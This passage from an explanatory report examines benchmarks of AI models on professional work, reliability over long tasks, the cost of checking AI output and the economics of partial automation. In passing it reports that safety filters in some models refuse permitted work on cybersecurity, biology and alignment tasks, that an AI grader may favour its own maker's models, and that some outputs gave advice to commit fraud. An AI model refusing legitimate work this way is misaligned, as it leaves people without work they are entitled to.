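There is better evidence that growth rates carry over from coding to other domains. Computer-use horizons went from about two minutes in March 2025 to perhaps 40 to 75 minutes by November 2026, doubling every four to five months. That is close to the recent pace in software, though the two horizon figures come from different benchmarks and the second is a crude estimate. Mertens and colleagues also found that newer models had improved by similar amounts in most job families.

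All of these fields may be favourable cases. METR suspects that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and computer use was the only domain with short horizons among the benchmarks in its study. It also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the US are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in the benchmarks. When AI could take over a whole field depends on the slowest of the skills involved. A skill with a horizon 40 times shorter than coding's would need a little over five doublings to reach coding's present level. That would take less than two years at four months per doubling, but nearly nine years at the pace of Tesla's driving software.

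## Benchmarks built from professional work

A model's coding skill is a poor guide to its other skills, so several organisations have built benchmarks from professional work. In February 2026 the best models scored 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Brand and Burnham. Models of the same generation earned these three scores, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the grading. The best score on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, was 12%.

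| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | SemiAnalysis |
| Content | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Tasks from 11 high-value fields |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them from their own work | Professionals wrote them, then made them harder | Freelancers had already completed most of them for clients | 14 data companies wrote them |
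| What the AI gets | A request and the files it needs | A request and a cluttered file system | The client's brief and the files it needs | A simulated workplace |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours | (8-hour limit for the agent) |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | An AI model with a rubric | Trained human evaluators | Varies by field |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
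| Best score at a later date | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) | – |

### Where the tasks come from

Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote GDPval's tasks, basing each one on something they had produced at work. Patwardhan and colleagues had other people review every task at least three times. The experts who graded the results rated 89% of the prompts as about as clear and detailed as real instructions and less than 3% as too detailed, although critics often complain that the prompts are unrealistically complete. OpenAI acknowledges that workers often have to find out what a task involves before anyone could write such instructions.

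The seven-hour average comes from the authors' own reports of how long the work took them, which reviewers checked. A few very long tasks raise the average considerably. Half the tasks in the full set take four hours or less.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test longer work across several applications. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks, which are set in 33 simulated projects, or "worlds". The folders in a world contain duplicates, half-finished work and files about unrelated clients. In one task, the agent has to calculate what payments to a company's shareholders would be worth today if the company converted to a real estate investment trust, and it must find the right documents among files on other companies. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer and the rest require a file. Vidgen, Mann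 and colleagues used language models during review to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham consider it unclear how well the resulting tasks represent ordinary work.

The Remote Labor Index is the only one of the four that consists mainly of work a client had already paid for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) advertised on the freelance platform Upwork and bought old projects from 358 freelancers for an average of $41 each. The original work had cost $633 on average, with a median of $200. They kept 240 projects from 550 submissions and a smaller number found elsewhere. Here too the average length is misleading, because half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

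Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development, the programming of the servers and databases behind a website, because evaluators must be able to see or hear the results. They also excluded work that requires a team and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search engines. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

This filter removes much of the programming that models do best, which makes AI look less capable of freelance work than it is. It also removes tutoring and project management, which would require an agent to deal with people, and this probably makes AI look more capable than it is. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

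### A ring, from brief to verdict

One client wanted to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of its emerald-cut stone (a rectangle). The freelancer had to deliver a new 3D model of the ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

The AI agent receives the same brief with a photo of the original ring and a table of its specifications. In the latest set-up from the Center for AI Safety, it works on a Linux desktop with design programs such as Blender and FreeCAD. It can operate them by typing commands or by taking screenshots and clicking. When it has a draft, a second agent opens the files, checks them against the brief and criticises them. The first agent revises its work until the second agent approves it or the project's budget runs out.

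Three human evaluators then compare the agent's files with the freelancer's for each project. Each gives a score from 1 to 3, and the majority decides. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject the agent's version. A 2 means the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's. A 3 means it is also better overall.

Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but its prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety says that a client would not accept the ring as finished work, so the project counts as a failure, just as an empty file would. A jewellery designer might have been able to finish Fable 5's ring in less time than it takes to start from nothing, but the automation rate does not include any such time saving.

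Failures at launch were often much more basic. In roughly 400 evaluations, 18% of the results had corrupt or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. To detect progress below the pass mark, Mazeika and colleagues also have evaluators compare the results of two AI agents and say which is closer to acceptable. They convert these comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with the freelancers' rating fixed at 1,000. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated side, and the best agent at launch was rated 509.

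### How much of the rise is due to better tools?

The automation rate rose from 2.5% for Manus, the best agent at launch, to 15.8% for Fable 5 in under eight months. Manus completed six of the 240 projects and Fable 5 about 38. Manus's six were also cheap, worth 1.2% of the total value of the set. With only 240 projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's rate by four or five percentage points in either direction. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5 because evaluators had judged only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model.

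Part of the rise comes from better working conditions. In the first round, agents had a $30 budget per project as well as the one-hour limit. Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents working on the desktop had to use weaker substitutes. Those working through a command line relied for video on a separate Google model that rendered text badly.

Poor tools probably don't explain most of the low scores in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even with more software installed and a much longer time limit. The newest set-up also added the critic, larger budgets and the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers. Scale AI's leaderboard doesn't list any model under both the launch conditions and the newest ones, so there is no way to tell how many points these changes added. They can't explain Fable 5's lead, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had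 nearly the same set-up and scored 8.3% and 6.3%. However, the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 three times their budget, mainly because the model costs more to run.

### Human and AI judges

GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they compared work on a given task, while evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11 minutes per project at launch. Yet reported agreement between judges is higher on the Remote Labor Index, at 94% compared with 71% on GDPval.

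The two figures can't be compared directly, because chance alone would produce much more agreement on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. On GDPval, graders get half credit for agreement when one calls a result a tie and the other calls it a win, and graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time. The 71% agreement is well above that but leaves plenty of room for error. On the Remote Labor Index, almost every project failed at launch, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The evaluators were surely not guessing, since many of the failures were obvious, but the figure is little evidence that they would agree on a borderline case like the ring. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

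Appearance also affects GDPval's results. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The graders were right to care about the squares, since a professional would have to fix them in a client's document, but part of a model's score therefore depends on faults unrelated to its grasp of law or accounting.

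OpenAI also trained an AI grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on work from the more capable OpenAI models, perhaps because the grader is an OpenAI model and language models tend to favour their own answers.

The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was much less accurate on new models. Besides overrating GPT-5.5, it accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while humans accepted 8.3%. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge's difficulty operating design programs, a weakness AI agents have both when producing 3D models and when grading them. The judge's tuning may also have contributed. Its acceptance threshold was set on work from older models, which often had obvious faults, so it may be too lenient for work that looks finished.

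Brand and Burnham find AI grading reasonable on APEX-Agents because its rubrics list fairly objective facts. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for their projects but found that a design could meet every rubric item and still fall short of professional standards. AI grading is therefore easier to trust for a financial figure than for an animation.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, less than 24% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, the three older tests. Testers allowed the model different amounts of reasoning in these runs, but the difference was hardly large enough to explain such a gap in scores.

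The pass standard probably explains much of the difference between GDPval and APEX-Agents. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, a result passes APEX-Agents only if it meets every criterion. If a task has ten independent criteria and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, it passes the task about 35% of the time. On GDPval, an expert compares the AI's version with a human's and can prefer the AI's despite a mistake, because the human's may also contain mistakes.

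The same explanation doesn't work for the Remote Labor Index, because its standard is close to GDPval's and may be more lenient. Patwardhan and colleagues had new graders review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. The graders rated about half of GPT-5's results acceptable but worse than the professional's, 29% bad or catastrophic, and the remaining 23% better than the professional's. Usable work can therefore lose on GDPval, whereas a score of 1 on the Remote Labor Index is supposed to mean that a client would reject the work.

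GDPval's noisier grading also narrows the range of scores. When experts often disagree, a model whose work is slightly worse than a professional's still wins a fair share of comparisons. Evaluators disagree much less when the work has an obvious defect, such as an advertisement with missing scenes.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both provide all the context the AI needs, so missing context can't explain the difference in their scores either. On APEX-Agents, the agent has to search for context, which may explain some of the low scores.

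Task length is a plausible reason, which Brand and Burnham mention, but the evidence is mixed. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours a freelancer had needed increased. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at quicker jobs such as transcribing music. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate a time horizon from its data.

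The most likely remaining reason is the kind of work and the tools it requires. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a language model can write or generate with code. Remote Labor Index projects involve animations, 3D models and music, which an agent has to check but can't easily turn into text. The successes at launch were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts, which fits this explanation. Making a chart for a web page is a programming task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete one to a professional standard. Among these freelance projects, coding skill helps most with those that can be delivered as code.

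### GDPval scores since February

The 74% was the best score as of February, and several later results are hard to compare with it. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but IBTimes UK reported this gain without absolute scores. The ranking company Artificial Analysis runs its own adaptation, GDPval-AA. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compares models' results with one another rather than with professionals' work, so the ratings can't measure how close models are to human quality.

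Benchmarks built from professional work can show whether a strong coding model is also strong at office work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on its index of coding agents, but rated it about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2. With that gap, Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, where a turn is one round of acting and looking at the result. Astra may have stopped before polishing its work, a fault in how it works that would be easier to correct than a lack of knowledge. Astra did beat Sol on a test of business workflows, so it is not worse at everything outside coding.

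### What a high score is worth at work

Brand and Burnham think that even near-perfect scores on the three older benchmarks would show that people can usefully delegate tasks to AI, but not that AI can replace them. They compare the benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow part of a programmer's job.

OpenAI's figures make it possible to estimate how much time such delegation would save. Suppose a professional asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task alone if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

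T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time the professional takes to do the task alone, and w is the share of drafts that are good enough. On the 220 public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times faster than a person, so M is about 4.5 minutes, and OpenAI uses 39% for w. The total is 360 minutes, which makes the professional only 1.12 times faster than working without the model.

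If we use GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, count ties as good enough and leave the other numbers unchanged, the total falls to about 219 minutes and the professional works 1.8 times as fast. Even if every draft were good enough, the review would still take 109 minutes, which limits the speed-up to about 3.6 times. A gain of that size would change an occupation considerably, but all of it depends on having somebody who can review the work.

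The estimate is pessimistic in some respects, because a professional would usually repair a poor draft instead of discarding it and would review faster with practice. But it also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes the reviewer misses. The new graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and one such mistake could cost more than many good drafts save.

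### Does a cluttered workplace lower scores?

Kan and colleagues consider GDPval inadequate for testing today's models because OpenAI designed it before agents were widely used. GDPx therefore puts its tasks in simulated workplaces. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance example in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search some 2,000 files for the facts it needs. Each task has a default limit of eight hours. The French site menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* reports that some fields use pass-or-fail grading while others allow partial scores, and that SemiAnalysis averages three attempts and weights all 11 fields equally.

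Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Some of the low scores in other fields reflect refusals, because safety filters in Opus 5.5 and Astra sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Astra ranks first when those three fields are excluded.

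The drop from 74% on GDPval to 12% on GDPx can't be attributed to irrelevant files, because SemiAnalysis changed too many other things at once. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, so the best score was low by design. The snack-company deal might be just as hard for a model given only the ten relevant files.

Separating the two effects would require testing the same task in a tidy and a messy version. OpenAI did something similar when it shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The short prompts left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5's win rate fell, mainly because the model struggled to work out the missing context. This is better evidence than GDPx that realistic conditions lower scores, but it comes from one model released in 2025, and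 it tests incomplete instructions rather than crowded folders. Clutter doesn't always hurt the AI. In METR's experiment with meaningless file names, people became slower and o1 became more successful.

Realistic tasks are difficult partly because they require raising issues that nobody asked about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on 50 tax assignments with a median of 30 files each. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, and the best score is 10.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one assignment, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered that either date would preserve her tax exemption on up to $250,000 of gains. In five attempts, it never mentioned that she would lose this exemption if the sale slipped past August 2027. Opus 5.5 mentioned the deadline every time. Astra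 had the relevant dates and applied the rule correctly, so better-organized files would not have prevented the omission.

Hong found that models also fell short on the everyday tasks of Epoch AI's staff, so low scores in realistic settings also occur outside benchmarks whose makers searched for hard tasks. Clutter's specific contribution to these low scores remains unknown.

On GDPx, too, the best coding model did not lead in every field. Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly led in software engineering, but Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design.

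### Commercial interests

Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI sell training data and evaluations to AI companies, and demand for both is higher if benchmarks show that models still need a lot of improvement. Scale AI also runs the human grading for the Remote Labor Index, though its partner, the Center for AI Safety, is a non-profit. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and AI to subscribers and has publicly predicted that AI revenue will be concentrated in the kinds of industries GDPx covers. The 14 start-ups it relied on to write the tasks sell training data to AI companies, as Tamindir notes. All of these firms have a reason to prefer hard tests. OpenAI has a reason to prefer results that make its models look useful, although an Anthropic model came first when OpenAI launched GDPval.

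None of this proves the results wrong, and outsiders can check some of them. Mercor has published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their rubrics and model answers, but developers can now train on them. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private so that developers can't train on them, but this leaves outsiders only ten examples for judging whether the projects and verdicts are fair. OpenAI graded models at launch on the 220 GDPval tasks it has made public, so some of the later gains may come from training on those tasks or close copies.

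## Why completing tasks may not replace a worker

An employer can do without someone to review a model's work only if the model rarely fails, and a high average score on separate tasks doesn't guarantee that. Even a very reliable model may leave a worker plenty to do, because most jobs include tasks it can't do and depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will get 50 steps in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). This calculation assumes that every step is necessary, one error doesn't make another more likely, and the agent never repairs a mistake.

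Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data without having to define a step. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

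S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the success rate on a task of length t. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter instead of a third. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

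If the model is right, the need for reliability delays automation by a fixed interval, because all the horizons double at the same rate. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At a doubling time of four months, the delay is about two years.

### Three curves for the same data

Ord thought his curve matched the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, although it has one parameter instead of two. Hamilton (2026) then tried the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall over time. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for the people METR had timed. In February 2026, Ord accepted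 this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his claim that the rate is constant.

The choice of curve matters a great deal for an employer who needs high reliability. The figures below are for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant failure rate | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
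| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 18 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |

Hamilton found that the logistic curve fit better for seven models and the Weibull curve fit better for seven. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the data are. Ord reports that at 99% reliability, the fitted Weibull curves give horizons only a twentieth as long as the logistic ones, and he calls the true values "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

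The failure rate can also fall without agents becoming more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. After two hours, almost all the attempts that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so further failures are rare even though the failure rate on each task never changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of this kind could produce any logistic horizon curve with a slope of up to about 0.7 per doubling, a range that includes METR's average.

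Zhao used repeated runs to distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls as the agent works, the two-hour run should succeed more often. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise, but in the newer data this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that long tasks are like longer versions of short ones, which METR's data can't confirm. The paper is therefore more useful as a warning against using a horizon curve to infer how agents behave during a task than as evidence that they deteriorate.

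Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether any smooth curve of this kind is right. They let the data from 228 tasks and 26 models determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human, and found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Zhao, they also found that a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task will often fail it again, so retrying is less likely to make it reliable, but a manager can more easily learn which tasks to give to a person.

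### What recovery changes

The 61% in the 50-step example assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. If it notices and fixes 80% of its errors before they do damage, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and its chance of completing all 50 steps rises to 90%. Every horizon becomes about five times longer, but if the agent fixes the same share of errors throughout the task, the 99% horizon is still about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

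People may handle long tasks better than AI models do. Ord noticed that METR's human baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the success rate with each doubling of length, when under his model it should be squared.) The baseliners may have been better at correcting mistakes, or the average may combine strong and weak programmers, which makes success decline more slowly with length, as combining easy and hard tasks does.

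Models sometimes make more errors after a mistake instead of recovering from it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors. Multiplying the success rates of single steps can therefore overstate how reliable a chain of steps is.

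The problem disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. In a test where models had to do all the additions in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps if errors were independent. Sinha and colleagues point out that when per-step accuracy is already high, small gains let a model complete much longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the 50% horizon, from 69 steps to 138. The argument that errors must accumulate is therefore weak for mechanical steps. The experiment is weaker evidence about real projects, where an agent has to choose the steps and may not find out that one was wrong.

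Correcting errors could also become harder as models improve. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on agents, describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. If the corrections introduced no new errors, 5% of the strongest model's answers would still be wrong, compared with 25% of GPT-3.5's. The strongest model would therefore need less help, though that help might be harder to provide. *LEAD* (2026), which studies long puzzles, concludes that scaling improves individual steps but doesn't stop errors from accumulating, and that agents need to break such tasks into smaller parts.

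How soon AI will be reliable enough to leave unchecked also depends on the kind of work. In Mertens and colleagues' survey of workers, the failure rate on text-based tasks halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, cutting failures from 30% to 1% would take about five halvings, or 11 to 14 years, compared with two to four years in Ord's model. This extrapolation could be too pessimistic, because disagreements among graders may keep measured failures above 1% however good the models are. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues.

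### The cost of checking

Delegation can save time long before an agent is reliable if somebody can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a worker T minutes, checking the agent's version takes c minutes, and the agent costs almost nothing to run. Every attempt takes c minutes to check and every success saves T minutes, so delegation saves time only if the success rate is higher than c/T.

METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes to assess an attempt. If review takes that long, delegating a five-minute task saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time, but for a 20-minute task the threshold is 17.5%. GDPval's tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review, which gives a threshold of 27%. Delegation therefore saves more on longer tasks, but only if they don't take proportionally longer to check. A lawyer who has to look up every citation in a brief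 may save very little time by delegating it.

The threshold rises quickly if checks miss some of the failures. For a one-hour task with a ten-minute check, the rule gives a threshold of 17%. If the check misses one failure in ten, and a missed failure takes ten hours to fix later, the average failure takes 114 minutes to fix instead of 60. The agent then has to succeed at least 56% of the time.

If nobody checks an agent's work, delegating a task is worthwhile only if the expected cost of mistakes is less than the cost of doing the task. For critical work that is hard to verify, Kwa mentions a required success rate of 98%, which is the break-even rate when a mistake costs 50 times as much as the task. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time may therefore be worth using when a person checks its work, but still be far from replacing that person.

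*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way for organisations to automate some tasks without checking all of the AI's work. Experts first evaluate a sample. A rule then releases the answers that should meet the organisation's quality standard and sends the other tasks to people. With enough evaluations, the method reaches the highest safe automation rate that the workflow allows under the rules considered. The paper also shows that the number of evaluations needed depends on the margin of quality and the confidence required, and more flexible methods can't fundamentally improve on this. Sampling suits a company that handles thousands of similar claims much better than one that handles a few unusual contracts.

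In METR's note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, Kwa argues that the time people spend on failures is also why doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if a better agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes longer. If each one takes twice as long, people save no time on interventions. To convert a horizon into a speed-up, Kwa would use data such as screen recordings to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

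### The slowest part of the job

If AI does 80% of a job instantly and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job becomes at most five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a share s of the work by a factor of k makes the whole job 1/((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. A tenfold speed-up of the 80% makes the whole job 3.6 times as fast, and further progress on the same tasks can't raise that above five. Extending AI to another tenth of the job would raise the limit to ten. Past a certain point, an employer therefore learns more from a test of the remaining tasks than from a higher coding score.

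Economists make a similar argument about the whole economy. Charles Jones calls activities that hold back total output in this way "weak links". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single constant for how well human and AI labour can substitute for each other, but acknowledges that the real relationship is probably more complex and changes over time.

How well each task is done can matter as much as how fast. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe but still makes an unacceptable dish. He traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of each task to get the quality of the product. Ten tasks done at 90% quality give a product at about 35%, and one task at zero makes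 the product worthless.

In this model, automating some tasks can make the remaining human ones more valuable. If machines do nine of the ten tasks perfectly, a worker who raises the quality of the last one from 90% to 95% improves the product's quality by five percentage points. If the other nine were also at 90%, the same improvement would add only 1.9 points.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that workers have limited time and can concentrate on whatever the machines don't do. For example, a worker splits the day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. Output is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 0.4. It is worse at the task than the worker was, but the worker can now spend the whole day on the other one, so output rises to 1 × 0.4, or 0.4. A benchmark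 that compares the worker and the machine only on the automated task would miss this gain.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when only some of their tasks are automated, and that adding up the automatable tasks in a job overstates job losses. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or not at all, so a gradual improvement in AI can change a job suddenly.

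For wages to rise, people must still do the remaining task better than machines, and the task must be hard for others to learn. If displaced workers can easily take it up, competition may hold pay down. The number of jobs also depends on demand. If each worker produces three times as much and customers buy only twice as much, a third of the workers are no longer needed, however valuable the remaining task is. Any protection that task gives workers ends when AI can do it too.

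The order of tasks affects how much checking they require. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as a chain. If AI can do steps two, three and four of a job, a worker may need to check only the result of step four. If it can do steps one, three and five, the worker has to take over after each one. Two jobs with the same share of automatable steps can therefore offer very different savings. A firm may even give AI a step that a person does better, because doing it by hand would break the chain. Demirer and colleagues report evidence that steps done by AI cluster, and that AI is used less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered.

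### Context and learning on the job

In *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails, even though this usually takes much less time than the software tasks that models could already do in early 2025. Models can write a plausible email quickly, but they often lack the information it should contain. Answering a message about a possible job requires knowing whether the recipient is interested and when they are free, and following up on a conversation requires knowing what was said.

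Some of this is easy to fix, for example by giving the model access to a calendar. Supplying the rest might require a company to record office conversations, which raises privacy and security problems. The email example also shows the limits of dividing work into small pieces. Epoch AI argues that each piece depends on context from the others, and that it is hard to work out which piece caused a failure. It therefore calls it absurd to conclude that an AI able to do every one-second task could in principle do the whole economy's work one second at a time.

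Employees also acquire context by working. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are valuable largely because they learn from their failures and keep making small improvements, whereas a model begins each session with the same abilities. He compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. An agent that stays as new to a project as METR's contractors were has to work out the same context again for every task, and can get it wrong each time.

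One reply is that a model with a long enough horizon could study the project first, as new employees do, and keep notes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes research on agents that save their repairs and reuse them in later tasks. Notes should work well for facts such as which test suite to run, but less well for skills that people find hard to describe. If researchers solve this problem, AI could have an advantage over human workers, since what one copy learns could be passed on to all the others. Patel himself expects AI's value to rise sharply at that point.

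Companies can also reorganise work so that agents need less unwritten knowledge. *The Orchestration Gap* (2026) argues that automation in operationally complex industries stalls because nothing coordinates the parts of a process, even where AI can do those parts. Its proposed system tracks each case, blocks results that break known rules, and sends a person any decisions that need authorisation. This is a plausible explanation of why a capable model might have little effect in a badly organised office. However, the paper does not measure how much each stage of its plan would save, and writing down all the rules and exceptions is itself a large job.

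### Could coding skill be enough?

Coding could be the skill that matters most, even if coding scores are weak evidence of how well an AI would do other work today, such as nursing or management. AI research consists largely of writing and running software. An AI that could do all the programming might speed up that research, which could lead to systems with the skills that current ones lack, including learning on the job. AI 2027's forecast relies on a step of this kind, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, faster and more cheaply.

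Chess shows the risk of treating one skill as a route to all the others. Epoch AI cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or even a day, and notes that some researchers at the time saw chess as highly relevant to general intelligence. The argument that coding leads to other skills is much stronger than it was for chess, because a coding agent can use its skill to build a better AI system and a chess program can't.

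Research has its own bottlenecks, though. If a project spends half its time on programming and half on choosing experiments and waiting for the results, instant programming only doubles the pace. Epoch AI considers limited computing power for experiments a crucial reason researchers disagree about timelines. Better code can ease this limit by reducing the computing power experiments need or catching mistakes before they run, but someone still has to choose the right experiments, which models struggled to do in Epoch's trial. Faster research may also not give models every other skill. To learn to negotiate with suppliers, a model may need data from real negotiations, which coding agents can't produce by themselves.

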